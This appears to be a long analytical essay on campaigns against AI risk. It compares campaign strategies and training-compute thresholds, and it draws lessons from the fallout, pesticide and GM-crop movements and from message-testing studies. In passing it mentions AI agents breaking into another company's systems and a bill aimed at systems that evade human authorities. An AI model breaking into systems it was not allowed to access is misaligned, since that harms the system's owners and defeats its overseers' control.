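lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient. The assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, as they disclose, and the comparison flatters ControlAI somewhat. Its total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures. The other 93 signatories sit at Westminster, and about half of those are MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on Europe, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months, though it had a sympathetic press and an existing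 network of Eurosceptics. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, against roughly 70 a year for ControlAI at Westminster, but it was asking them to back a specific bill.

The strongest case for PauseAI's view in that comparison is the Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and more than a hundred allied organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. A constituency of supporters can evidently help turn signatures into law, but this one was far larger than any that AI campaigners have built.

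ControlAI then raised its demand. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the original statement was meant to build awareness and a coalition, and that staff began arguing for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Some may have balked at a ban, or ControlAI may not have reached them in time. Still, a campaign with a few professional staff changed its demand within two years and kept substantial support, which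 fits Leicht's view that small groups adapt easily.

Expert campaigns can drift too. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the peer leading ControlAI's campaign, said that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as recognition of superintelligence as a threat. A government could make that investment without reducing the danger.

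The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI had mostly been talking to backbenchers. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but the gap helps to explain how a campaign could persuade a hundred legislators without persuading the government.

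Burnham moved towards part of ControlAI's position that autumn. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The September letter had asked him to use the G20 in much this way. But none of his four proposed guardrails is a ban. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists them as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public confidence that AI is a force for good. ControlAI may have made him more receptive, but he had other reasons to act. He cited research by the government's AI Security Institute, and he spoke just after attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

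### Encode and the narrow option

Leicht's model of a good organisation is Encode, an American youth group. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was fifteen, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk scores. About 56 per cent of voters rejected the measure. The bail industry had also spent millions of dollars opposing it, so the new student group probably contributed little to the result.

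Leicht praises Encode for combining its youth appeal with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Politicians can see why young people would care about such legislation, and people can support it without believing in superintelligence.

Encode also works on frontier AI. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and pay for annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year Encode and its allies got a law by asking for less. Newsom signed SB 53, also co-sponsored by Encode, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that spend billions on computing power.

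These California bills are weak evidence that narrow groups work, because neither was a narrow youth issue. Encode and other policy organisations won SB 53 through what looks much like expert lobbying. Encode's narrow identity also did not protect it from suspicion. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, subpoenaed Encode for documents about its funding and its work on SB 53. Encode said Musk had not funded it.

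### Capture and manufactured support

The subpoena suggests that opponents will question the authenticity of any effective critic, whether or not it belongs to a mass movement. Leicht's argument about the 2025 Senate vote is also hypothetical, since he has no example of senators discounting public concern about AI because campaigners had organised it. His worry is most reasonable for pressure that takes the least effort to produce. PauseAI has a tool that lets supporters email a representative in under a minute, and a politician might well dismiss a thousand such emails. Votes are much harder to dismiss, and in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

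There is more evidence for Leicht's prediction about capture. Many people at the London march in February 2026 came because of concerns about copyright, water or corporate power. PauseAI's leaders say these marchers settled on a pause of their own accord at the assembly afterwards, but they said this while raising money. They have also run a campaign that starts with the threat to jobs and moves on to catastrophe, which is close to what Leicht said organisers would have to do.

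So far the other causes have mostly kept their own organisations. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes Pull the Plug, ControlAI and an artists' campaign called Stealing Isn't Innovation, which has about 800 signatories and objects to companies training AI on copyrighted work without paying. An artist who wants to be paid can join that campaign instead of one about AI risk, and a licensing deal could satisfy her without slowing AI.

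Capture could also happen in Congress, where politicians can answer a general demand for action with whatever measure suits them. After the November elections, Lau and colleagues found Democrats and outside groups proposing mandatory incident reports, audits of AI systems that help build better AI, liability rules and a government power to halt dangerous models. The exit poll doesn't show which of these voters wanted, or whether they mainly wanted cheaper electricity. Leicht can point out that voters cared about AI even though a safety movement hadn't organised most of them. PauseAI can answer that politicians will decide for themselves what those voters meant if there is no organised demand.

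### Comparing demands

A good demand is simple enough for supporters to repeat, lets outsiders check whether a company or country has complied, and stays useful as the technology changes. No demand in the AI debate does well on all three.

| Demand | Simplicity | Verifiability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Easy to explain, hard to rally people around | Easy to check that a report exists, hard to check that it is complete | High |
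| Licensing | Fairly simple, familiar from medicines | Good if the regulator can find and test every model | Depends on regular updates |
| Liability | Simple principle, complicated law | Courts check after the harm | High for ordinary harms, low for catastrophe |
| Conditional pause | Simple apart from the condition | Needs companies and countries to check each other | Low without a treaty |
| Ban on superintelligence | Very simple | Hard before anyone has built one | Goal lasts, technical limits do not |

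Transparency is the easiest of these demands to win, as SB 53 showed, and it can supply evidence for stronger rules. But a company can accurately disclose a serious danger and still continue what it was doing.

Under licensing, a company has to wait for government approval. The American bill to ban superintelligence would require that approval before companies develop or release the most advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A licensing regulator needs tests that companies can't easily pass with a dangerous model, and staff who can keep improving those tests.

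Liability needs less foresight from the government, since the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to look for dangers themselves. But it works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

A conditional pause appeals to people who fear that stopping alone would let someone worse take the lead. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. Leaders risk little by making such promises while nobody expects the condition to be met. The promises become more useful if every major developer makes the same one, names the event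 that would trigger it and agrees on who will check.

A ban on superintelligence is the simplest demand but the hardest to write into law. The British bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading human authorities. That capability may not be apparent until after training, so the bill also includes monitoring and limits on earlier steps towards such a system. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Lawyers could argue for years about whether existing systems already do that. To avoid such arguments, legislators look for something they can measure, usually the amount of computation used in training.

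### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

A training threshold applies to models whose training takes at least a set number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's total is six times its number of parameters (adjustable values) times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in its training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

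Most companies don't publish the numbers needed for this calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has estimated them for those companies.

| Model | Announced or released | Estimated training operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
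| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Over 10²⁶ | Yes |

When the first open letter calling for a pause came out in March 2023, GPT-4 was the only publicly known model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A demand to train nothing above that threshold would have stopped GPT-4's successors and left almost every other product alone. By the middle of 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it, from a dozen developers, so the same demand would have halted much of the industry.

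The threshold had also become too loose. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of 10²⁵ operations but performed about as well as leading models that had used far more. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as one proposed treaty's estimate has it, a developer could have matched the original GPT-4 with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, already below the threshold, and with about 8 × 10²³ after three.

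Leicht used a threshold of around 10²⁵ as an example of a demand that had gone out of date. A year later, the House version of the American ban bill used that figure. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would have the head of a new department adjust the threshold every year. Until that department was running, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above the threshold. At 10²⁵, this would stop companies from updating many products already in use, as well as from developing new ones.

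Annual adjustment only helps if the official knows which way to move the number. Campaigners who fear a particular level of ability, such as GPT-4's, would need the threshold to keep falling, and it would soon cover small companies and university laboratories. Those who want to burden only the few giant companies with the largest projects would need it to rise, because companies have been using several times more computation each year for their biggest training runs. A movement that had campaigned for 10²⁵ would have trouble explaining either change to its members.

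Leicht is right about demands that contain a number, but a mass movement's demand does not need one. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence named no threshold, so no change in training methods has made it obsolete. The drawback of omitting the number is that supporters leave it to people with more patience for technical detail, including the industry's lobbyists. *S. 2938* (2025), a bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI, puts its threshold at 10²⁶. According to Congress Docket, the energy secretary could change the definition only with Congress's approval. Few people at a march would notice the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but in mid-2025 the higher threshold would have exempted most of the models on Epoch's list.

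## Teaching the public about a risk it cannot see

Few voters can judge a limit on training computation, since they have never seen the danger it is meant to prevent. Campaigners against fallout and pesticides had the same difficulty. Radioactive strontium has no taste, and a robin killed by DDT looks like any other dead robin. Those campaigners pointed to familiar things in which scientists could measure the hazard, such as milk, earthworms and children's teeth. AI campaigners cannot measure the catastrophe they fear most in this way, so they have had to work on the wording of their warnings instead. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments to find out which warnings persuade people.

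### Teeth and fallout

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Newspapers began to write about fallout regularly, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, assured Americans that the amounts reaching them were harmless. Hardly anyone outside the government had measurements to compare with the commission's.

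Many scientists worried most about strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium. Rain brought it down onto pasture, cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and their bodies built the strontium into growing bones and teeth. Scientists could not take bone from living children, but children shed twenty baby teeth. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in the journal Nature that researchers collect them.

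That December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a St. Louis citizens' group whose founders included the biologist Barry Commoner, took up the idea and set up the Baby Tooth Survey with the dental schools of the city's two universities. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran it for the first few years. Parents sent in a tooth with a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and how the baby had been fed. The child got a button for giving a tooth to science. A single tooth held too little strontium to measure well, so the laboratory pooled teeth from children born at about the same time. By 1970 the survey had collected around 320,000 teeth.

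Reiss published the first results in Science in November 1961. In children born in the early 1950s, strontium-90 levels rose with year of birth as testing increased. Later work found roughly fifty times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born around 1950.

That last figure can't explain why governments banned atmospheric tests in 1963, although people often cite it as the reason. Children begin to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured a tooth from a child born in 1963 until around 1969. By the time of the treaty, the public had the smaller rise that Reiss reported, along with government measurements of strontium in milk. The teeth also showed exposure, not illness. A fifty-fold rise from almost nothing can still be a small dose, and the survey couldn't show how many children would develop cancer.

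The committee took no official position on whether testing should stop. Commoner believed that scientists should supply the facts and leave the decision to citizens. But he had taken a position himself in May 1957, when he helped the chemist Linus Pauling draft an appeal for an international agreement to end the tests. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, delivered it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. A Senate subcommittee later demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him collect the signatures, and he refused.

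Pauling also estimated that fallout would cause many thousands of cancers and birth defects around the world. He assumed that the risk is proportional to the dose, so even a small dose carries some risk. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, disputed this in a televised debate in 1958. The dispute was partly about presentation, because an official could call the risk negligible and Pauling could call it a massacre using the same figures. For example, if fallout gave each person a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, hardly anyone would notice the change in their own risk, but 30,000 people would die in a world of three billion.

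It is unclear how much public education about fallout contributed to the 1963 test ban. President Kennedy clearly thought the health argument would persuade voters. When he presented the treaty on television that July, he spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer, and said that even a small number of cases was not a matter of statistics. But he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, Khrushchev was falling out with China, and both countries had just finished large series of tests.

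The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that the treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which spread fallout, but allowed tests underground. This evidence is ambiguous, because the two sides had also failed to agree on inspections for underground tests. Governments removed most of the fallout that campaigners had taught the public to fear, but they continued the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

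### A book that others could check

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist who had worked for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, built on what people had learned about fallout. In the opening chapters of *Silent Spring*, she compared pesticides to strontium-90, another invisible substance that moves through soil and food into the body. The New Yorker ran extracts in June 1962, and the book came out in September.

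Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* starts with a fable about a town where the birds have died and families are falling ill. Carson then says that the town doesn't exist, but that each of its misfortunes has happened somewhere. The rest of the book describes real cases. In one, towns sprayed elm trees with DDT to kill the beetles that spread a tree disease. The leaves fell, earthworms ate them and stored the poison, and robins died after eating the worms the next spring. Carson included more than fifty pages of sources. She did not ask for a ban on all insecticides, although her opponents often wrote as if she had.

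The chemical industry began responding to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* before the book went on sale. Velsicol, which made two of the pesticides she criticised, wrote to her publisher hinting at legal action. Monsanto published a parody in which insects overrun an America without pesticides. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, warned that following Carson would return the country to the Dark Ages. He and Carson both appeared in a CBS television programme in April 1963, where he repeated his case. Three of the programme's five sponsors withdrew before it aired.

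Readers who knew no chemistry could not tell whether Carson or her critics were right. Kennedy had already asked his science advisers to look into pesticides, and the President's Science Advisory Committee reported in May 1963, less than eight months after *Silent Spring* was published. The committee accepted that pesticides had greatly helped farming and public health, but it found that officials knew too little about the long-term effects and recommended phasing out the most persistent toxic ones. It also credited Carson with informing the public. Scientists with no product to sell had now confirmed her main point, though they left some questions open, and her warnings about cancer rested on weaker evidence than her account of harm to birds. The federal ban on most uses of DDT took another nine years.

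She was also lucky in her timing. That summer Americans had learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects, and many were ready to hear that a widely used chemical might be dangerous.

The nearest thing to *Silent Spring* in the AI debate is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Shortly before it was published, Leicht cited it as a sign that safety advocates were trying to build a popular movement. Its claims are harder to check than Carson's, because a committee could have counted robins but can't inspect an AI system that nobody has built. The closest equivalent to Kennedy's panel is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with advisers from about thirty countries. The report can show the public that serious researchers worry about losing control of AI, but it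 also shows that experts disagree about how likely that is, so it can't back Yudkowsky and Soares the way the 1963 committee backed Carson.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City. Peace groups hoped it would turn viewers against the arms race, and the Reagan administration was worried enough to send the secretary of state to speak on ABC right after the film.

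William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans just before and just after the 1983 broadcast of *The Day After* and found almost no change in their opinions on nuclear policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who also compared opinions before and after, found slight effects at most. Viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film didn't suggest what to do about it. The viewer who mattered most may have been Ronald Reagan, who saw it a few weeks early and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, though he already wanted to cut nuclear arsenals.

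The polls don't support the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that *The Day After* succeeded in mobilising the public. A film can draw an enormous audience and start a national conversation without changing what people want their government to do.

An experiment on climate change suggests that stories about successful collective action might do better. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) gave some of their roughly 6,000 participants information about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law, and showed others a short fictional film about people campaigning for such a policy. The information barely changed people's belief that government responds to citizens, but the film raised it by half a standard deviation, a large effect for a short video. The film also increased donations to lobbying organisations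 by 19 per cent and the share of people looking up climate marches by 54 per cent. Its characters acted together and achieved something, while those in *The Day After* mostly suffered. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but no more than that, because the two studies measured different things forty years apart. Still, a filmmaker who wants people to campaign against dangerous AI should probably show characters campaigning.

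### Which AI warnings move people

In 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) says the trial tested eleven arguments about AI's harms, including surveillance and biased algorithms, to see which made people willing to act. Environmental damage ranked first and human extinction last. Job losses, which people mention most when unprompted, ranked much lower than environmental damage.

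The researchers turned the results into an index, on which environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores only compare the arguments with each other, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of the people who read about extinction were willing to act. Suppose the index divides each argument's effect by the largest one. If the environmental argument had raised willingness to act by 10 percentage points, a score of 14 would stand for 1.4 points. If it had raised willingness by only 2 points, the same score would stand for about 0.3. A campaigner therefore can't tell from the index alone whether even the highest-scoring argument is worth printing on a leaflet.

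The middle of the ranking is also less certain than the ends. If each participant read one argument, each group had about 300 people. With groups of that size, two equally persuasive arguments could easily end up six or seven percentage points apart by chance.

Truthout, which republished Social Change Lab's account, adds that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety. This is weaker evidence than the ranking, because the researchers could randomly assign arguments but not anger. People who already distrust technology companies may be quicker both to get angry and to sign petitions, in which case making other people angry would achieve less than the result suggests. A study of 24,785 Change.org petitions, described in PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, found that outrage helped posts about a petition spread but did not always bring in signatures.

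Anger requires someone to blame. This fits the advice in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from the FrameWorks Institute, an American communications research group. The guide recommends stressing that people make decisions at every stage of designing and using AI. A warning about a machine that escapes everyone's control gives the audience nobody to blame unless it names the company that built it.

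Trippenbach and his co-workers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to care more about AI risk. They are therefore not a neutral source, but their method was sensible. In October 2025 they wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This forced choice stops people from rating everything highly.

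Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction did worst overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. As Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, one message about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. With only three messages for each theme, one badly written message can make the public seem not to care about the issue. A forced choice also produces a winner even if none of the messages would move anyone to act.

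Jobs ranked first in America and well down the list in Britain. This may be because the countries differ, or because one study asked which messages people found compelling while the other measured whether reading a message made them more willing to act. The American team's focus groups suggest another possible reason. People who worried about their jobs seldom thought of politics and felt it was up to them to retrain. A data centre, by contrast, needs planning permission, and residents can ask the council to refuse it.

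Both teams found that messages about extinction did badly. They used different methods in two countries, so AI campaigners should take the result seriously. The American team's explanation is less secure because it relies partly on terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death by rejecting the message. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's central findings.

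The extinction argument can still be useful despite its poor average results in surveys. A movement's first organisers are a tiny and unusual part of the public, and Trippenbach's team concede that warnings of extinction moved many people who now work on AI safety. ControlAI used the same argument with British parliamentarians, and nearly half of those it newly approached signed its statement. The survey results matter more to a campaign that wants 100,000 signatures than to one that wants 100 committed staff or legislators.

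### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They were testing a long-standing criticism of the AI safety movement, that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, fraud and other harms that are already happening. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms or the benefits of AI. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

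This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But reading a few headlines takes little attention, while newspaper space and legislators' time are limited. An experiment on individual readers can't show whether discussion of extinction displaces discussion of bias in newspapers or legislatures.

Campaigners may not have to choose between present harms and future catastrophe if people can worry about both. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard each message. The firm recommends that speakers start with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and finally turn to future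 catastrophe. The firm reports that this order worked with both sexes and both political camps. The findings can suggest a script, but there was no randomised comparison to show that the order of topics caused the response.

Companies are running tests too. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which the consultancy Teneo surveyed 2,004 adults to find out which arguments change British attitudes to AI. According to its subtitle, the paper is meant to help readers win the argument. Industry spokespeople can now measure which arguments work, which White-Stevens had to guess when he opposed Carson.

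### Saying and doing

Most of these experiments measured what people said about a message or what they said they would do. A field trial with Extinction Rebellion shows that such answers can be misleading. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, tested the group's advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that a gentle, polite message would motivate them, but in practice they responded better to urgent messages that told them what to do and showed floods near home.

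Larger actions are harder to produce. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed attitudes, by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages did best in another large study, which compared 17 approaches among 31,324 Americans. This is a further reason not to build a whole campaign on anger.

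Some trials of AI messages have measured whether people sign a real petition. In Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed one for AI regulation by the end. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also tracked signatures on Change.org in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that people knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effect on jobs and wanted the government to act. Signatures are better evidence than promises, but signing takes only a few seconds. No published AI message trial has followed people for months to see who joined a group or changed their vote.

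In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier Manifund appeal to fund this kind of research, Social Change Lab's director listed the risk that messages which work in an experiment would fail outside it. The appeal also names the group's recent funders, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. A climate funder has an obvious interest in a finding that environmental arguments work best, but the group also raised money for work on AI safety and animal rights, and random assignment limits how much a funder's preferences could affect the results.

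### Concern in the polls

Polls in 2026 found a lot of concern about AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), based on a June survey of 2,055 British adults, reports that 52 per cent thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. The rise is small, and chance alone could produce a change of three points if the earlier poll was about as large. More interesting, because it describes behaviour, is the finding that 42 per cent deliberately limit their use of AI, though the main reason they gave was privacy rather than a threat to humanity.

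ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports on another King's study, in which 57 per cent of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. Simperl's *More fear than hope* (2026) reports from the same research that 30 per cent of men but only 18 per cent of women thought AI would be good for humanity.

None of these figures measures how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. *UK Compass*, a study with focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, claims that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. The American exit poll of November 2026 suggests the same, but the pollsters raised the subject themselves and included data centres in the same question. AI almost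 certainly mattered more to voters in late 2026 than a year earlier, but these polls don't show by how much.

Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, while 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear power station, according to Waging Nonviolence. The main reasons people gave for opposing data centres were environmental concerns and the lack of community consent. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If that is right, opponents of data centres may be easier to interest in other AI rules than their stated reasons suggest.

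### Training specialists

A campaign also needs people who can explain the risk accurately to officials and answer their follow-up questions. This is a different job from persuading the public, and poll numbers are a poor measure of how well a campaign does it.

American doctors taught the public about the dangers of nuclear war. In 1962 members of a new Boston group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, described in the New England Journal of Medicine what a nuclear attack would do to their city. The group faded, then revived in the late 1970s under the paediatrician Helen Caldicott. Its doctors held symposia around the country, where they described a one-megaton bomb falling on the host city. They stuck to what doctors know, such as the fact that one such bomb could leave tens of thousands of people with severe burns, while the whole country had specialist beds for perhaps two thousand.

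The talks also reached the public, but only doctors could act on them directly. In the early 1980s the Pentagon asked civilian hospitals to set aside beds for casualties from a large war overseas. Some refused because their staff saw the plan as preparation for nuclear war. The refusals are a better sign that the training worked than applause at a symposium, though they didn't remove any weapons.

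AI safety has its own training programmes. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, runs short online courses on AI risk and policy. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in American government offices. Horizon's fellowships have drawn suspicion. Politico reported in 2023 that a foundation worried about AI catastrophe was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress.

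These programmes often report how many people graduate, or what share of them later work in the field. Those figures can overstate the effect of a selective course. If 80 of its 100 graduates take jobs in AI safety but 60 of them would have done so anyway, the course has added 20 people to the field. Comparing graduates with applicants who only just missed a place would give a fairer estimate. Courses for officials could also test whether participants come away with a better understanding of the proposals and the arguments against them.

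A course on AI risk should not be judged by how frightened its students are. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more worried about particular risks. A good course might leave a student calmer about chatbots and more worried about AI-designed pathogens.

### When a persuasive frame misleads

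A message that tests well can still give people a false idea of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. They note that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so his case may make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. They then recommend using vivid stories of present harms to make AI more salient, "regardless of how common they may be". The death and the lawsuit over it are real, but a campaigner who uses one case to suggest an epidemic is misleading people.

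Invented stories carry a similar risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in which accounts of one identifiable victim raised concern the most. The most effective account described someone killed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, which has not happened. Carson also opened with an invented story, but she told her readers so as soon as it ended.

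Statistics can be wrong even when nobody means to deceive. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao overstated the relative water use of a proposed Google data centre in Chile by a factor of about a thousand, because a source had confused litres with cubic metres. She corrected the figure after a critic noticed the error. Many people concerned about AI had reason to want the original figure to be true, so campaigners should take the most care in checking the statistics that best support their case.

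Campaigning on water use when the real fear is extinction is harder to fault, because water use is a legitimate concern and nobody has to mention every worry on every leaflet. But supporters may feel used if they learn that the organisers cared about something else, and the organisers may get only what they asked for. Truthout describes how campaigners in Uruguay went to court and learned that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google made the project smaller, dropped water cooling, and went ahead. This was a victory for residents who wanted to protect their water supply, but it did little for anyone who had joined them to slow AI. Disarmament campaigners were in much the same position in 1963, when nuclear tests moved underground rather than stopping.

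## Building and paying for a coalition

People rarely oppose a technology for the same reason. A campaign that wants to unite artists, trade unionists and people afraid of extinction has to decide what to ask for, who will run it and whose money to accept. The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops had no headquarters or common leader, yet it helped keep them out of most of Europe's fields, although powerful companies had expected to sell them there.

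### How Europe turned against GM crops

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins carried a clear label and cost less than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought them. Environmental groups had been warning about GM crops since the 1980s, but few people had listened.

A month later the British government admitted that BSE, or "mad cow disease", was the most likely cause of a fatal brain disease in ten young people. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. Europeans came to distrust official assurances about food just as officials began giving assurances about GM soya, even though BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. That spring the EU approved imports of a Monsanto soybean that could survive the company's weedkiller. The first cargoes arrived in the autumn, already mixed with ordinary soya.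 Manufacturers used soya in about 60 per cent of processed foods, so shoppers could not avoid it as they could the purée.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the early protests against GM food, and others joined for their own reasons. Consumer organisations wanted labels. Organic farmers feared that GM pollen would contaminate their crops. The Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, objected to dependence on seed companies. In January 1998 some of its members, including José Bové, ruined a store of GM maize seed. Churches and development charities worried about patents on seeds that poor farmers need. In 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food. In Britain over a hundred organisations eventually supported the Five Year Freeze, a campaign to suspend the growing, import and patenting of GM crops. Between 1996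 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

Supermarkets turned this opinion into a commercial problem for the industry. In March 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. GM soya saved retailers very little and tasted no better to shoppers, and Brazil could supply conventional soya. Once one chain could advertise itself as GM-free, the others risked losing customers if they did nothing. By the end of April 1999, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco had followed, as had the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé in Britain. Monsanto had spent about $5 million in 1998 on a European advertising campaign to persuade the public, but retailers and manufacturers were already changing their orders.

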